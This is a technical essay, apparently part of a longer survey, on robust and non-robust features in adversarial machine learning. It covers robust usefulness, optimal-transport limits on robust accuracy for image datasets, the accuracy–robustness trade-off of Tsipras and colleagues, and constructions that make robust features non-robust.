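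The experiment supports the criterion only indirectly. The network's task is reconstruction, so the inputs have no class label to correlate with, and Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation of the original definitions. The faint inputs are the easiest to attack, but they also matter least to the squared reconstruction error, since ignoring one adds 1/900 as much error as ignoring a strong input. This small effect on the error does not explain the result by itself, because ordinary training kept all the faint inputs at the two highest sparsity levels, but it may have contributed.

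The part of an input's amplitude that follows the label determines its break-even radius, so a large amplitude alone is not enough to make a feature robust either. If the noise in input 1 had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the input would vary more than twice as much over the data, but its break-even radius would still be 1. Its usefulness would fall from 0.707 to 0.316.

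## A whole classifier as one feature, and the best one a dataset allows

The definitions also apply to a trained classifier whose outputs are +1 and −1, since any function from inputs to real numbers counts as a feature. Treating a whole classifier as one feature relates its usefulness to its accuracy, the figure engineers usually report, and makes it possible to work out how robust a dataset's best feature could be.

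### Accuracy on a different scale

The product y·C(x) is +1 when the classifier C is right and −1 when it is wrong. If its standard accuracy is a, the average of the product is a − (1 − a), so

E[ y·C(x) ] = 2a − 1

An adversary lowers the product from +1 to −1 by finding an allowed perturbation that causes an error. The lowest value is therefore +1 on inputs that C classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation and −1 on all others. If r(ε) is the robust accuracy at radius ε, then

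γ(ε) = 2r(ε) − 1

A classifier with 97% accuracy has a usefulness of 0.94, and a coin toss has a usefulness of zero. Robust usefulness is negative exactly when robust accuracy is below one half, so an accurate classifier counts as a robust feature if its robust accuracy is 51% but as a useful non-robust feature if it is 49%.

These formulas use the outputs as they stand, whereas the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues first give each feature mean zero and variance one. A classifier already meets that condition if it predicts the two classes equally often. Otherwise, let m be its average output on unperturbed data. After shifting and scaling, its robust usefulness is

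( 2r(ε) − 1 − m·E[y] ) / √(1 − m²)

When the classes are of equal size, E[y] is zero, and scaling only multiplies robust usefulness by a positive number, so the dividing line stays at a robust accuracy of one half. The line moves when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the inputs have label +1 and the classifier predicts +1 for 90% of all inputs, then m and E[y] are both 0.8, and the classifier is non-robust whenever its robust accuracy is below 82%, the accuracy of random guesses made in the same proportions (0.9² + 0.1²). The examples and results below all assume two classes of equal size. With ten classes, as in the full CIFAR-10 task, a random guess is right one time in ten, and one half has no special meaning.

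### When the average and the sign disagree

For real-valued features, accuracy does not determine usefulness. Suppose a feature equals 0.1005y on 99% of the inputs and −9.95y on the other 1%, with both labels equally common in each group. Its mean is zero and its mean square is 0.99 × 0.0101 + 0.01 × 99 = 1, as required. Its sign matches the label 99% of the time, but its usefulness is 0.99 × 0.1005 − 0.01 × 9.95 = 0, because the few large errors cancel the many small successes.

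Conversely, a feature that equals 3.15y on 10% of the inputs and −0.1y on the rest has a usefulness of about 0.22, although its sign is wrong on 90% of the inputs. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a feature with usefulness ρ has the right sign on at least a share ρ² of the inputs, so a usefulness of 0.9 guarantees the right sign on at least 81%.

That guarantee does not hold under attack, because the feature is scaled to variance one only on unperturbed inputs. For example, suppose a feature equals the label on every unperturbed input. On 99.8% of inputs, no allowed perturbation lowers y·f(x), but on the other 0.2% the adversary can push it down to −1,000. The robust usefulness is 0.998 − 2 = −1.002, so this is a useful non-robust feature, even though its sign has a robust accuracy of 99.8%. A negative robust usefulness therefore does not by itself show that an adversary can often fool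 a classifier.

A positive one does guarantee something. For any threshold t, a feature f gives a classifier that predicts +1 when f(x) is above t and −1 otherwise. Let r_t(ε) be the robust accuracy of that classifier. Averaging the lowest values of f over the positive inputs and its highest values over the negative ones gives

2γ(ε) = ∫ ( 2r_t(ε) − 1 ) dt

where the integral runs over all thresholds. If γ(ε) is above zero, the expression in brackets must be above zero for some t. So every robust feature yields at least one threshold classifier that beats guessing under attack.

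The formula also explains why the feature with 99% accuracy has no usefulness. Thresholds between −0.1005 and 0.1005 give an excellent classifier, with a bracket of 0.98, but span a range only 0.2 wide. Thresholds further out, up to 9.95 on either side, give classifiers slightly worse than guessing, with a bracket of −0.01, over a range nearly 20 wide. The two contributions cancel because usefulness adds up performance over all thresholds, whereas accuracy depends only on the one the classifier uses.

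Tsilivis and Kempe avoid the problem by defining both quantities through the sign of the feature φ (phi):

ρ = E[ 1{sign φ(x) = y} ]

γ = E[ inf_{δ} 1{sign φ(x+δ) = y} ]

The symbol 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so ρ is the standard accuracy of the feature's sign and γ is its robust accuracy. A feature is useful if its sign is more accurate than always guessing the more common class. Multiplying a feature by a positive number does not change its sign, so features don't have to be scaled to variance one in this version. But adding a constant can change the sign, so the choice of zero as the threshold matters.

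Tsilivis and Kempe also use a stricter definition of non-robustness, calling a useful feature non-robust only if its robust accuracy is zero or very close to it. They reason that otherwise the adversary has not fully defeated the feature. A classifier with 90% standard accuracy and 30% robust accuracy is robust by that standard but non-robust by the correlation definition, because its robust usefulness is −0.4. The useful non-robust features that Tsilivis and Kempe found with the neural tangent kernel met the stricter standard, so the sign of each, taken as a feature itself, is non-robust under both definitions.

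### Robustness curves that cross

Because γ(ε) = 2r(ε) − 1, a classifier's robust usefulness curve can be computed from the robustness curve of Göpfert and colleagues, which plots robust error, 1 − r(ε), against the radius, and vice versa. For a classifier, each input has a single critical distance, which is the size of the smallest change that leads to a wrong answer, or zero if the answer is already wrong. At ε, the robustness curve equals the share of inputs whose critical distance is at most ε. A real-valued feature has no such distance, since an attack may gradually reduce its agreement with the label.

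Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the inputs whose predicted class an adversary can change, whether or not the prediction was right. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a margin curve of zero at every radius, even though it has learned nothing. The robustness curve avoids this flaw because it starts at the ordinary error rate.

With a curved decision boundary, the shape of the robustness curve can depend on the norm. In one example, Göpfert and colleagues place every data point at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola that separates the classes. Robust error jumps from zero to one at radius 1 against an ℓ2 adversary, but rises in several steps against an ℓ∞ adversary because the points lie at different ℓ∞ distances from the parabola.

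PGD at a fixed radius gives one point of the curve. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on each image. The resulting distances give the whole curve at once. Like PGD, these attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the shortest distance found for each image.

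Two classifiers' curves of robust accuracy against radius can cross even on a dataset of four numbers. Suppose the inputs 0 and 10 have label +1 and the inputs 1 and 20 have label −1, all equally likely. Classifier A predicts +1 below 0.5 and between 5.5 and 15, and −1 elsewhere, so it gets all four inputs right. Classifier B predicts +1 below 15 and −1 elsewhere, so it gets only the input 1 wrong. Just past radius 0.5, an adversary can push the inputs 0 and 1 across A's boundary between them, and A's robust accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. B's boundary is 5 away from the nearest input, so B's robust accuracy stays at 75% until radius 5, which is higher than A's between radius 0.5 and 5.

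The same thing happens with trained networks. Of the CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues compared, their adversarially trained one had the lowest error at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. At 4/255, its error was 68%, against 57% for a network trained with a different robust loss. Both radii are within the range researchers commonly report.

For example, Scionis and colleagues compared two networks under the ℓ2 norm, one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At the standard radius of 0.5, the first network had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, and the second had 58.9%. At larger radii the order reversed. On an index that measures the area under the whole curve, as a percentage of the best that the tested networks achieve together, the first network scored 59.5 and the second 60.4. Such reversals beyond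 the standard radius were not common under every norm. For ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The area also has a drawback, because it hides the radii at which a network does well.

Training at a single radius may also affect the shape of the robustness curve. Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changed at a radius of about 0.1 for networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of that size on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They suggest that the networks may have overfitted to the radius, with training moving the decision boundary just far enough from the data to withstand those perturbations. A single figure for robust accuracy would not show this change in slope.

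### The highest robust usefulness that a dataset allows

Classifier B has a robust usefulness of 0.5 at radius 2. Whether another feature could do better depends only on the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* starts from the observation that if an adversary can turn two inputs from different classes into the same perturbed input, no classifier can be right about both. With a norm ball of radius ε, this is possible when the two inputs are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can move each to the midpoint.

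The same reasoning limits real-valued features, provided their values have a bound. Take any feature f with values between −1 and +1, without scaling it to variance one. Suppose that x has label +1, x′ has label −1, and both can reach the point z. The lowest value of f around x is at most f(z), and the lowest value of −f around x′ is at most −f(z). These add up to at most zero, so a pair of this kind cannot raise the average. An input outside any pair can contribute at most 1. If there are n inputs in each class and k separate pairs, with no input in more than one pair, then

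γ(ε) ≤ (2n − 2k) / 2n = 1 − k/n

The right-hand side is the share of inputs left without a partner. Forming as many pairs as possible gives the lowest limit.

Some classifier always reaches this limit. By the König–Egerváry theorem, if at most k disjoint conflicting pairs can be formed, some set of k inputs includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. No two of the remaining 2n − k inputs conflict, so a classifier that need not be robustly correct on those k inputs can assign each of the others its correct label throughout the surrounding ball. Its robust accuracy is (2n − k)/2n, and its robust usefulness is twice that minus one, or 1 − k/n.

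For distributions in general, the matching becomes an optimal transport problem, which is to move one class's distribution onto the other's so that as little probability as possible travels further than 2ε. Let D(ε) be that smallest amount of probability. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* both prove that the lowest possible robust error is ½(1 − D(ε)). Since γ(ε) = 2r(ε) − 1, the highest possible robust usefulness is D(ε).

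In the dataset of four numbers, no inputs from opposite classes are within reach of each other below radius 0.5. At radius 0.5, the inputs 0 and 1 form a pair. At radius 4.5, the inputs 1 and 10 also come within reach, but this does not add a pair, because 1 can belong to only one pair. At radius 5, the inputs 10 and 20 can also form a pair, so all four inputs are paired.

| Radius ε | γ(ε), classifier A | γ(ε), classifier B | Highest possible γ(ε) |
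|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Between 0.5 and 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 4.5 and 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 5 and 15 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A reaches the limit below radius 0.5, and B reaches it from there to radius 5. B does so by misclassifying the input at 1 even without an attack. Any classifier that gets all four inputs right must change its answer somewhere between 0 and 1, so an attack at radius 0.5 can make it misclassify at least one of those two inputs. It can still match B's robust accuracy at some radii. With the boundary at 0.4, for example, an attack at radius 0.5 can move the input at 0 across, but moving the input at 1 across takes a radius of 0.6. At radius 1, an attack can move either input across wherever the boundary lies, and the classifier's robust accuracy drops below B's. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* describes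 a similar conflict for two Gaussian classes. One classifier is best at every radius if the adversary's ball has the same shape as the spread of the data. Otherwise, the best classifier changes with the radius, and robustness requires giving up some standard accuracy.

The height of the limit depends on the bound on the feature's values. After scaling to variance one, B's robust usefulness is 0.58 between radii 0.5 and 5, above 0.5. The radius at which the limit reaches zero does not depend on any bound, because the argument about pairs holds for values of any size. Once every input has a partner, no feature is robust. Below that radius, some classifier has a robust accuracy above one half and is therefore a robust feature.

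We can find the largest break-even radius that any feature of a dataset can have by pairing every positive input with a negative one so that the widest gap in any pair is as small as possible, then halving that gap. For the four numbers, the best pairing joins 0 with 1 and 10 with 20, so the widest gap is 10 and the radius is 5. Linear features of the same data reach only 2.75, half the distance between the class means of 5 and 10.5. In the earlier example with positive inputs at −2 and 2 and negative inputs at 0, the widest gap is 2, so no feature can have a larger break-even radius than |x| − 1, whose radius is 1.

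A rougher bound also exists that uses only the average gap. The highest possible γ(ε) is at most the smallest average gap of any pairing, divided by 2ε. For the four numbers, the smallest average gap is 5.5, so the bound at radius 5 is 0.55, while the true value is zero. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* proves this bound and related ones, and describes them as often too loose to use in practice.

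### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* applies the matching to real images. It takes 2,000 training images from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 in each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. A program measures the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marks the pairs within 2ε of each other and finds the largest matching. This matching gives the lowest error that any classifier could have on those images under attack.

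Adversarially trained networks did worse than this minimum when PGD attacked them within an ℓ2 ball, and the gap widened as the radius grew, most on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, since PGD can miss harmful perturbations. Adversarial training failed to converge beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to the large share of images that attacks at such radii move close to the decision boundary.

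Under the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where it jumped to one half. The jump occurs because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which lets an adversary at radius 0.5 turn every image into the same uniform grey. So no feature of any image dataset with pixel values in this range can be robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 or more.

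Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in several datasets, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. They treat that distance as the radius at which any classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness. Under the matching rule, the trade-off starts at half that distance, because the adversary can move both images. The table gives the full and half distances in the ℓ∞ norm, along with a radius that they list as standard or that was used to train the networks they tested.

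| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Radius of first conflict | Radius in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.016 (4/255) |

Every radius in use is below the radius of first conflict, so the limit on robust usefulness on these samples is still 1 at those radii. For MNIST and the traffic signs, the margin is smaller than most people would guess from the full distance.

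In the sample of Risse and colleagues, the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 3.61 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the first conflict comes at a radius of about 1.8. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues was attacked at a radius of only 0.5, so conflicts between images in the sample cannot explain any of the gap between its standard and robust accuracy. They probably do not explain why training on cats and horses stopped converging at a radius of 1.5 either, although that experiment used a different selection of images.

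### What a sample cannot show

A limit of 1 on a sample is weak evidence about the distribution the sample came from. Suppose someone labels 4,000 photographs by tossing a coin. No feature of a new photograph can predict its label, so the highest possible usefulness on the distribution is zero. But if no two of the 4,000 photographs are within distance 1 of each other, the matching at radius 0.5 contains no pairs, and the limit on the sample is 1. A classifier can reach that limit by memorising each photograph's label and assigning it to the whole ball around that photograph.

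CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so even 10,000 of them are spread thinly. Two distributions can overlap heavily while every pair of sampled points is far apart. The matching also does not test whether a network can represent the best classifier, or whether training would find it. The table therefore supports the claim that the sampled images do not rule out robust classification, but it does not establish that a robust classifier for new images exists.

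A low limit computed on a sample is better evidence about the distribution than a high one. The best feature for a sample can fit accidents of that sample, so the limit computed on samples is, on average, at least as high as the true one. If a large sample contains many conflicting pairs, the distribution very probably imposes a real limit at that radius. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* reports minimum errors above zero for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and concludes that perfect accuracy under attack can be impossible even on the training images.

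### When a perturbation changes the true class

In all of these results, the perturbed input keeps its original label. That seems reasonable at small radii, since a person would still label the altered image the same way. At larger radii, an adversary may change an input so much that it truly belongs to the other class, and a feature that correctly follows the change then loses robust usefulness.

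Suppose x is a single number, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and its true class is always its sign, even after perturbation. The feature sign(x) then equals the true class at every point. Under the definition, though, an adversary can "fool" it on every input within ε of zero, so its robust usefulness is 1 − 2ε. At radius 0.6 this is −0.2, and the feature counts as non-robust even though it is never wrong about the true class. Robust usefulness cannot exceed the share of inputs that the matching leaves without a partner, which is 1 − 2ε up to radius 0.5 and zero beyond it, so no other classifier can score above zero at radius 0.6 either.

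With two inputs, keeping the label fixed can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose the first input is 0.3y, and the second is 5y on 95% of examples and −5y on the other 5%. The true class is always the sign of the first input. For example, the first input might measure the animal in a photograph and the second the background. At radius 1, an adversary can reverse the sign of the first input but not the second. The sign of the first input has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of −1, while the sign of the second has 0.9 for both. The definition therefore counts the background as the robust feature and the animal as the non-robust one, although reversing the first input changes which animal the picture shows.

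An alternative is to compare the prediction with the true class of the perturbed input. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* defines both this version and the usual one. If c(x) is the true class of x, the usual robust error of a classifier h is the share of inputs x for which some allowed perturbed input x′ gives h(x′) ≠ c(x). The alternative replaces c(x) with c(x′). According to the paper, Diochnos and colleagues call the usual version corrupted-instance risk and the alternative error-region risk, because in the alternative an attack succeeds only by reaching a region where the classifier is wrong.

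A classifier that always gives the true class has an error-region risk of zero at every radius, but its usual robust error may be above zero. Features can be treated the same way by replacing robust usefulness with the average lowest value of c(x+δ)·f(x+δ). In the example with two inputs, the sign of the first input then scores 1 at radius 1. The sign of the second scores −1, because the adversary can change the true class without changing the background.

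The two versions can differ only if the radius is large enough for a perturbation to change an input's true class. The alternative is harder to use because, while the usual version needs only the labels that come with the dataset, the alternative needs a true class for every perturbed input, including pictures that no camera would produce and that people might disagree about how to label or refuse to label.

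Distances between images in a dataset give only an upper bound on the radii at which the label can safely be treated as fixed. In the sample of Risse and colleagues, the closest two MNIST digits from different classes are 3.03 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a perturbation of that size can turn one digit into another. A smaller perturbation, such as redrawing a single stroke, might also change the digit, because the sample need not contain the closest possible pair. Finding out how small it could be would require asking people to label the altered images.

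## One strong input and many weak ones: how features combine

Most classifiers add up many features before taking the sign, so the definitions apply to each feature as well as to the sum, which can behave very differently. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution in which many almost useless inputs add up to a nearly perfect classifier, but a small perturbation makes that classifier wrong on almost every example.

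### A thousand weak inputs

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak inputs is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, and all the inputs are independent given the label. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as an example and show that the sign of the average of the weak inputs is more than 99% accurate if η is at least 3/√d, which is about 0.095 for d = 1,000.

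For an ℓ∞ adversary, the formula for linear features gives the usefulness and robust usefulness in the table. The last two columns show how often the feature's sign is right.

| Feature | ρ | Break-even radius | γ at ε = 2η ≈ 0.19 | Accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.710 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak input | 0.094 | 0.095 | −0.094 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
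| Average of 1,000 weak inputs | 0.949 | 0.095 | −0.949 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Averaging makes the weak inputs ten times as useful because their noise largely cancels. The average still has a mean of 0.095y, but the standard deviation of its noise is only 0.032. The adversary shifts every weak input by ε in the same direction, so its perturbations do not cancel and the average also shifts by ε. The break-even radius therefore stays at η.

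More generally, against an ℓ∞ adversary, the break-even radius of a sum with non-negative weights is the weighted average of its inputs' radii. No such sum of weak inputs can have a break-even radius above η, however many inputs it contains.

### Why high accuracy rules out robustness here

A classifier could also use the strong input, or combine the inputs in some nonlinear way. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this does not help. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

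δ·p/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The most accurate classifier possible for d = 1,000 has an error of about 0.05%, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%. Any classifier with more than about 97.4% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy below one half, so it is a useful non-robust feature at this radius.

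The proof uses a single attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak input and leaves the strong input unchanged. The weak inputs then have exactly the distribution they would have in an unattacked example with label −y. If the strong input was correct, it still indicates y after the attack, while the weak inputs indicate −y. Unattacked examples with label −y and a wrong strong input look the same. A classifier cannot distinguish the two, so whenever it classifies such an attacked example correctly, it misclassifies the matching unattacked one.

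The bound follows from how often the strong input is right or wrong. Let q be the classifier's error rate on unattacked examples whose strong input is wrong, and s its error rate on those whose strong input is right. Its standard error is (1 − p)q + ps, and its accuracy under this attack is pq + (1 − p)s. With p = 0.95, errors of the first kind add 0.05q to the standard error and 0.95q to accuracy under attack, which is 19 times as much. Errors of the second kind add 0.95s to the standard error and only 0.05s to accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed 19 times the standard error.

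The bound is tight at δ = 0.05, where a classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Even at radius η, no classifier can have robust accuracy above 95%, because the adversary can move the weak inputs of both classes to a mean of zero, so that only the strong input carries information about the label.

### What the theorem assumes

The result holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data. The strong input must sometimes be wrong, because the bound is uninformative when p = 1. The strong and weak inputs must also be independent given the label. Otherwise the weak inputs might reveal when the strong one is wrong, and attacked examples would no longer look like natural ones.

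The most restrictive assumption is that a small shift gives one class's weak inputs exactly the same distribution as the other's. This holds for Gaussian inputs with equal variance but fails in an example from *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019). Each of n inputs equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.5. With 22,500 inputs, the sign of their sum is about 99.9% accurate without an attack, but the sum's break-even radius is only 0.02, so the adversary can easily flip the sign. Rounding each input to −1 or +1 before summing removes the perturbation, so the classifier keeps its full accuracy.

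In this example, the raw and rounded inputs are equal on all natural data, but at radius 0.5 the raw input has a robust usefulness of −0.48 and the rounded input has 0.02. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier of the raw inputs has substantial error under attack, and that among unweighted sums of some of the inputs, those with higher standard accuracy are less robust. The trade-off comes from that family of classifiers, not from the data. In another of Nakkiran's constructions, a robust classifier exists but takes exponentially long to run.

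Training can also favour a fragile combination of features when a more robust one is available. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, for a theoretical model, gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of several predictive features instead of learning each one separately. A perturbation directed against that average then makes the network misclassify the input. They found the same tendency in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

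Which explanation fits real images depends partly on whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for them. Nakkiran assumes that one does, since people appear to classify images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. This is plausible, but it does not show that images resemble the distribution Tsipras and colleagues analyze. The trade-off can also occur without their strong input. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for Gaussian classes and found that these also face a trade-off, which grows when the classes differ in size.

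### The strong input is weak under another norm

The theorem also depends on the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ1 adversary is limited in the total size of its changes. It can reverse the strong input with a change of size 2, but needs a total of about 190 to shift all 1,000 weak inputs by 2η. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses the same distribution to show that a feature that is robust under one norm can be fragile under another.

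They proved that no classifier can withstand both adversaries. If the ℓ∞ radius is 2η and the ℓ1 radius is 2, any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which a constant classifier achieves. Suppose the ℓ∞ adversary reverses the weak inputs of examples with label +1, and the ℓ1 adversary reverses the strong input of examples with label −1. The two sets of altered examples then have the same distribution of inputs but opposite labels.

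The conflict is milder in trained networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each kind alone.

### Selecting inputs one at a time

For linear classifiers and an ℓ∞ adversary, labelling the individual inputs works quite well. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. With η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at radius 2η. Adversarial training gives the weak inputs no weight, because under attack each one counts against the correct label on average. The resulting classifier has accuracy p, both without an attack and under attacks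 of any radius below 1.

They tested the same idea on handwritten 5s and 7s from MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. They expected a pixel to help a robust classifier only if the average of the label times the pixel value, |E[yx_i]|, is at least ε. This average is the pixel's break-even radius. The adversarially trained classifier did give weight only to pixels above a threshold, while the ordinary one also used pixels with very weak correlations. Their accuracies under attack on test images were 74.65% and 14.95%. (The paper lists the adversarially trained classifier's standard test accuracy as 70.05%, probably a misprint, since standard accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy.)

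Tsipras and colleagues then dropped the weakly correlated pixels and used ordinary training to fit a classifier to the rest. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels back raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Goh's sum of weak directions in CIFAR-10

Goh used the same idea to build a useful non-robust feature from the truck and frog images, although no individual singular vector was one. Goh took all the singular vectors below a robustness threshold, chose each one's sign so that it correlated positively with the label, and added them with equal weight.

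Goh's adversary uses the ℓ2 norm, so the arithmetic differs from that of the thousand weak inputs. Singular vectors are perpendicular, and the features they define are uncorrelated over the data. If k of them have the same usefulness ρ and singular value λ, their sum has usefulness ρ√k and a break-even radius of ρλ√k, so the steepness of the line γ(ε) is still 1/λ. For example, a hundred directions with a usefulness of 0.05 each would give a sum with a usefulness of 0.5.

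The break-even radius cannot keep rising, though, because usefulness cannot exceed 1. For any weights, the sum's break-even radius is at most the largest singular value among its parts. The sum is therefore non-robust at any radius above Goh's threshold value of λ, however useful it becomes.

### Attributing the trade-off to the non-robust parts

These examples suggest that non-robust features are to blame for the whole conflict between accuracy and robustness. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, derives a statement of this kind. The classifier's total is a sum of terms H_l(x), one for each feature, and the loss is −y times the total. Liu assumes that a perturbation leaves every robust term unchanged and exactly reverses the sign of every non-robust term. The attack then raises the average loss by

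2·E[ y·Σ H_l(x) ]

where the sum includes only the non-robust terms. Liu concludes that the trade-off is "due entirely to the non-robust features" and would disappear without them.

Under the assumptions, which Liu describes as idealised, the perturbation does not change robust terms, so they cannot contribute to the loss increase. Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, however, a robust feature may lose most of its correlation with the label, and this loss adds to the gap. In the example with a thousand weak inputs, the strong input loses 0.19 at radius 2η.

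For other losses, Liu gives an upper bound that applies if the loss changes at most K times as fast as the total. A valid bound is 2K times the average size of the non-robust sum, or 2K·E[|Σ H_l(x)|]. Liu instead takes the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative values can cancel and make the bound too small.

The additive form is restrictive too. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) notes that splitting a classifier into a robust part plus a non-robust part is difficult in general when its output is nonlinear, as with softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities.

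Liu's formula also measures how much accuracy one classifier loses under attack, which is different from how much standard accuracy is lost by choosing a robust classifier instead. Removing the thousand weak inputs closes the gap between standard and robust accuracy, but lowers standard accuracy from 99.9% to 95%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports a similar tradeoff on real data. Suppressing non-robust features lowered accuracy on medical images like those used in training, although the robust features alone generalized much better to images of a different character.

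### What the parts say about the sum

One relation between the parts and the total holds without idealised assumptions. Let F = Σ w_f·f be a sum of features with non-negative weights, and let σ be its standard deviation over the data. Then

σ·γ_F(ε) ≥ Σ w_f·γ_f(ε)

where γ_F is the robust usefulness of F after scaling to variance one. The right-hand side allows the adversary to choose a separate worst perturbation for each part. In reality it must choose one perturbation for all of them, which can only do less damage. If every part with a positive weight is robust, the sum is therefore robust as well.

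The weights must not be negative. Suppose u is the label y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and t is 0.01y. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, both u + t and u are robust features. Subtracting u from u + t leaves t, which is perfectly useful but not robust at 0.05, because its break-even radius is 0.01. Ordinary training does not prevent a network from subtracting robust features in this way.

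The converse of the rule fails even with positive weights, since non-robust parts can have a robust sum. Let r be an input that always equals the label. Let v be an input that is 0.01 or −0.01 at random, regardless of the label, and let n = 100v. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the adversary can lower r by 0.05 and n by 5. After scaling, r + n has a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of −2.86, and the same is true of r − n. Yet their sum is 2r, whose robust usefulness after scaling is 0.95. To damage r + n the adversary must push v one way, and to damage r − n it must push v the other way. Liu's assumption excludes this case, because no perturbation can reverse both parts without reversing r. (Goh's second construction, which contaminates a robust feature with a useless one, produces parts of this kind.)

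The weak inputs of Tsipras and colleagues provide a less contrived example if the adversary uses the ℓ2 norm. At radius 1, each weak input is non-robust, with a robust usefulness of about −0.90. A classifier that averages them is a robust feature, with a robust usefulness of 0.63, because the adversary must spread its perturbation across a thousand inputs. Averaging raises the break-even radius from 0.095 to 3.

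Labelling each feature as robust or non-robust therefore does not determine whether a classifier is robust, and the features depend on the choice of axes. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) points out that rotating the axes can spread one strong signal thinly over many coordinates, each of which then looks predictive but non-robust. Rotation can also combine weak signals into a strong one. If one axis points along the average of the thousand weak inputs, that axis carries the whole signal, with a mean of 3y and a variance of 1, and the other 999 contain only noise. Rotation does not change the ℓ2 ball, so an adversary of radius 1 faces the same problem whether the data is described by a thousand non-robust features or a single robust one.

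## Altered copies of a robust feature: is the definition of non-robust features empty?

A small alteration can turn a robust feature into a useful non-robust one while leaving its values on natural inputs the same or nearly the same. Goh and Nakkiran each pointed out a way to do this. Nakkiran concluded that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous", because every dataset then has such features.

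### Mixing in a useless feature

Goh's alteration mixes a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is very sensitive to perturbation. Take two linear features and an ℓ2 adversary. Feature r has a usefulness of 0.9 and loses 0.2 per unit of radius, so its break-even radius is 4.5. Feature n has a usefulness of zero and loses 50 per unit of radius, because the data hardly vary along its direction: their standard deviation is 0.02 there and 5 along the direction of r. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and that the values of r and n are uncorrelated over the data. Adding a tenth of n to r and rescaling to variance one gives

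f = (r + 0.1n) / √(1 + 0.1²)

The usefulness of f is 0.9/√1.01 ≈ 0.896, barely less than that of r. Since the directions are perpendicular, their slopes combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so f loses √(0.2² + 5²)/√1.01 ≈ 4.98 per unit of radius. Its break-even radius is therefore only about 0.18.

| Weight on n | Usefulness | Break-even radius | γ at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
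| 0.01 | 0.900 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.18 | −1.59 |
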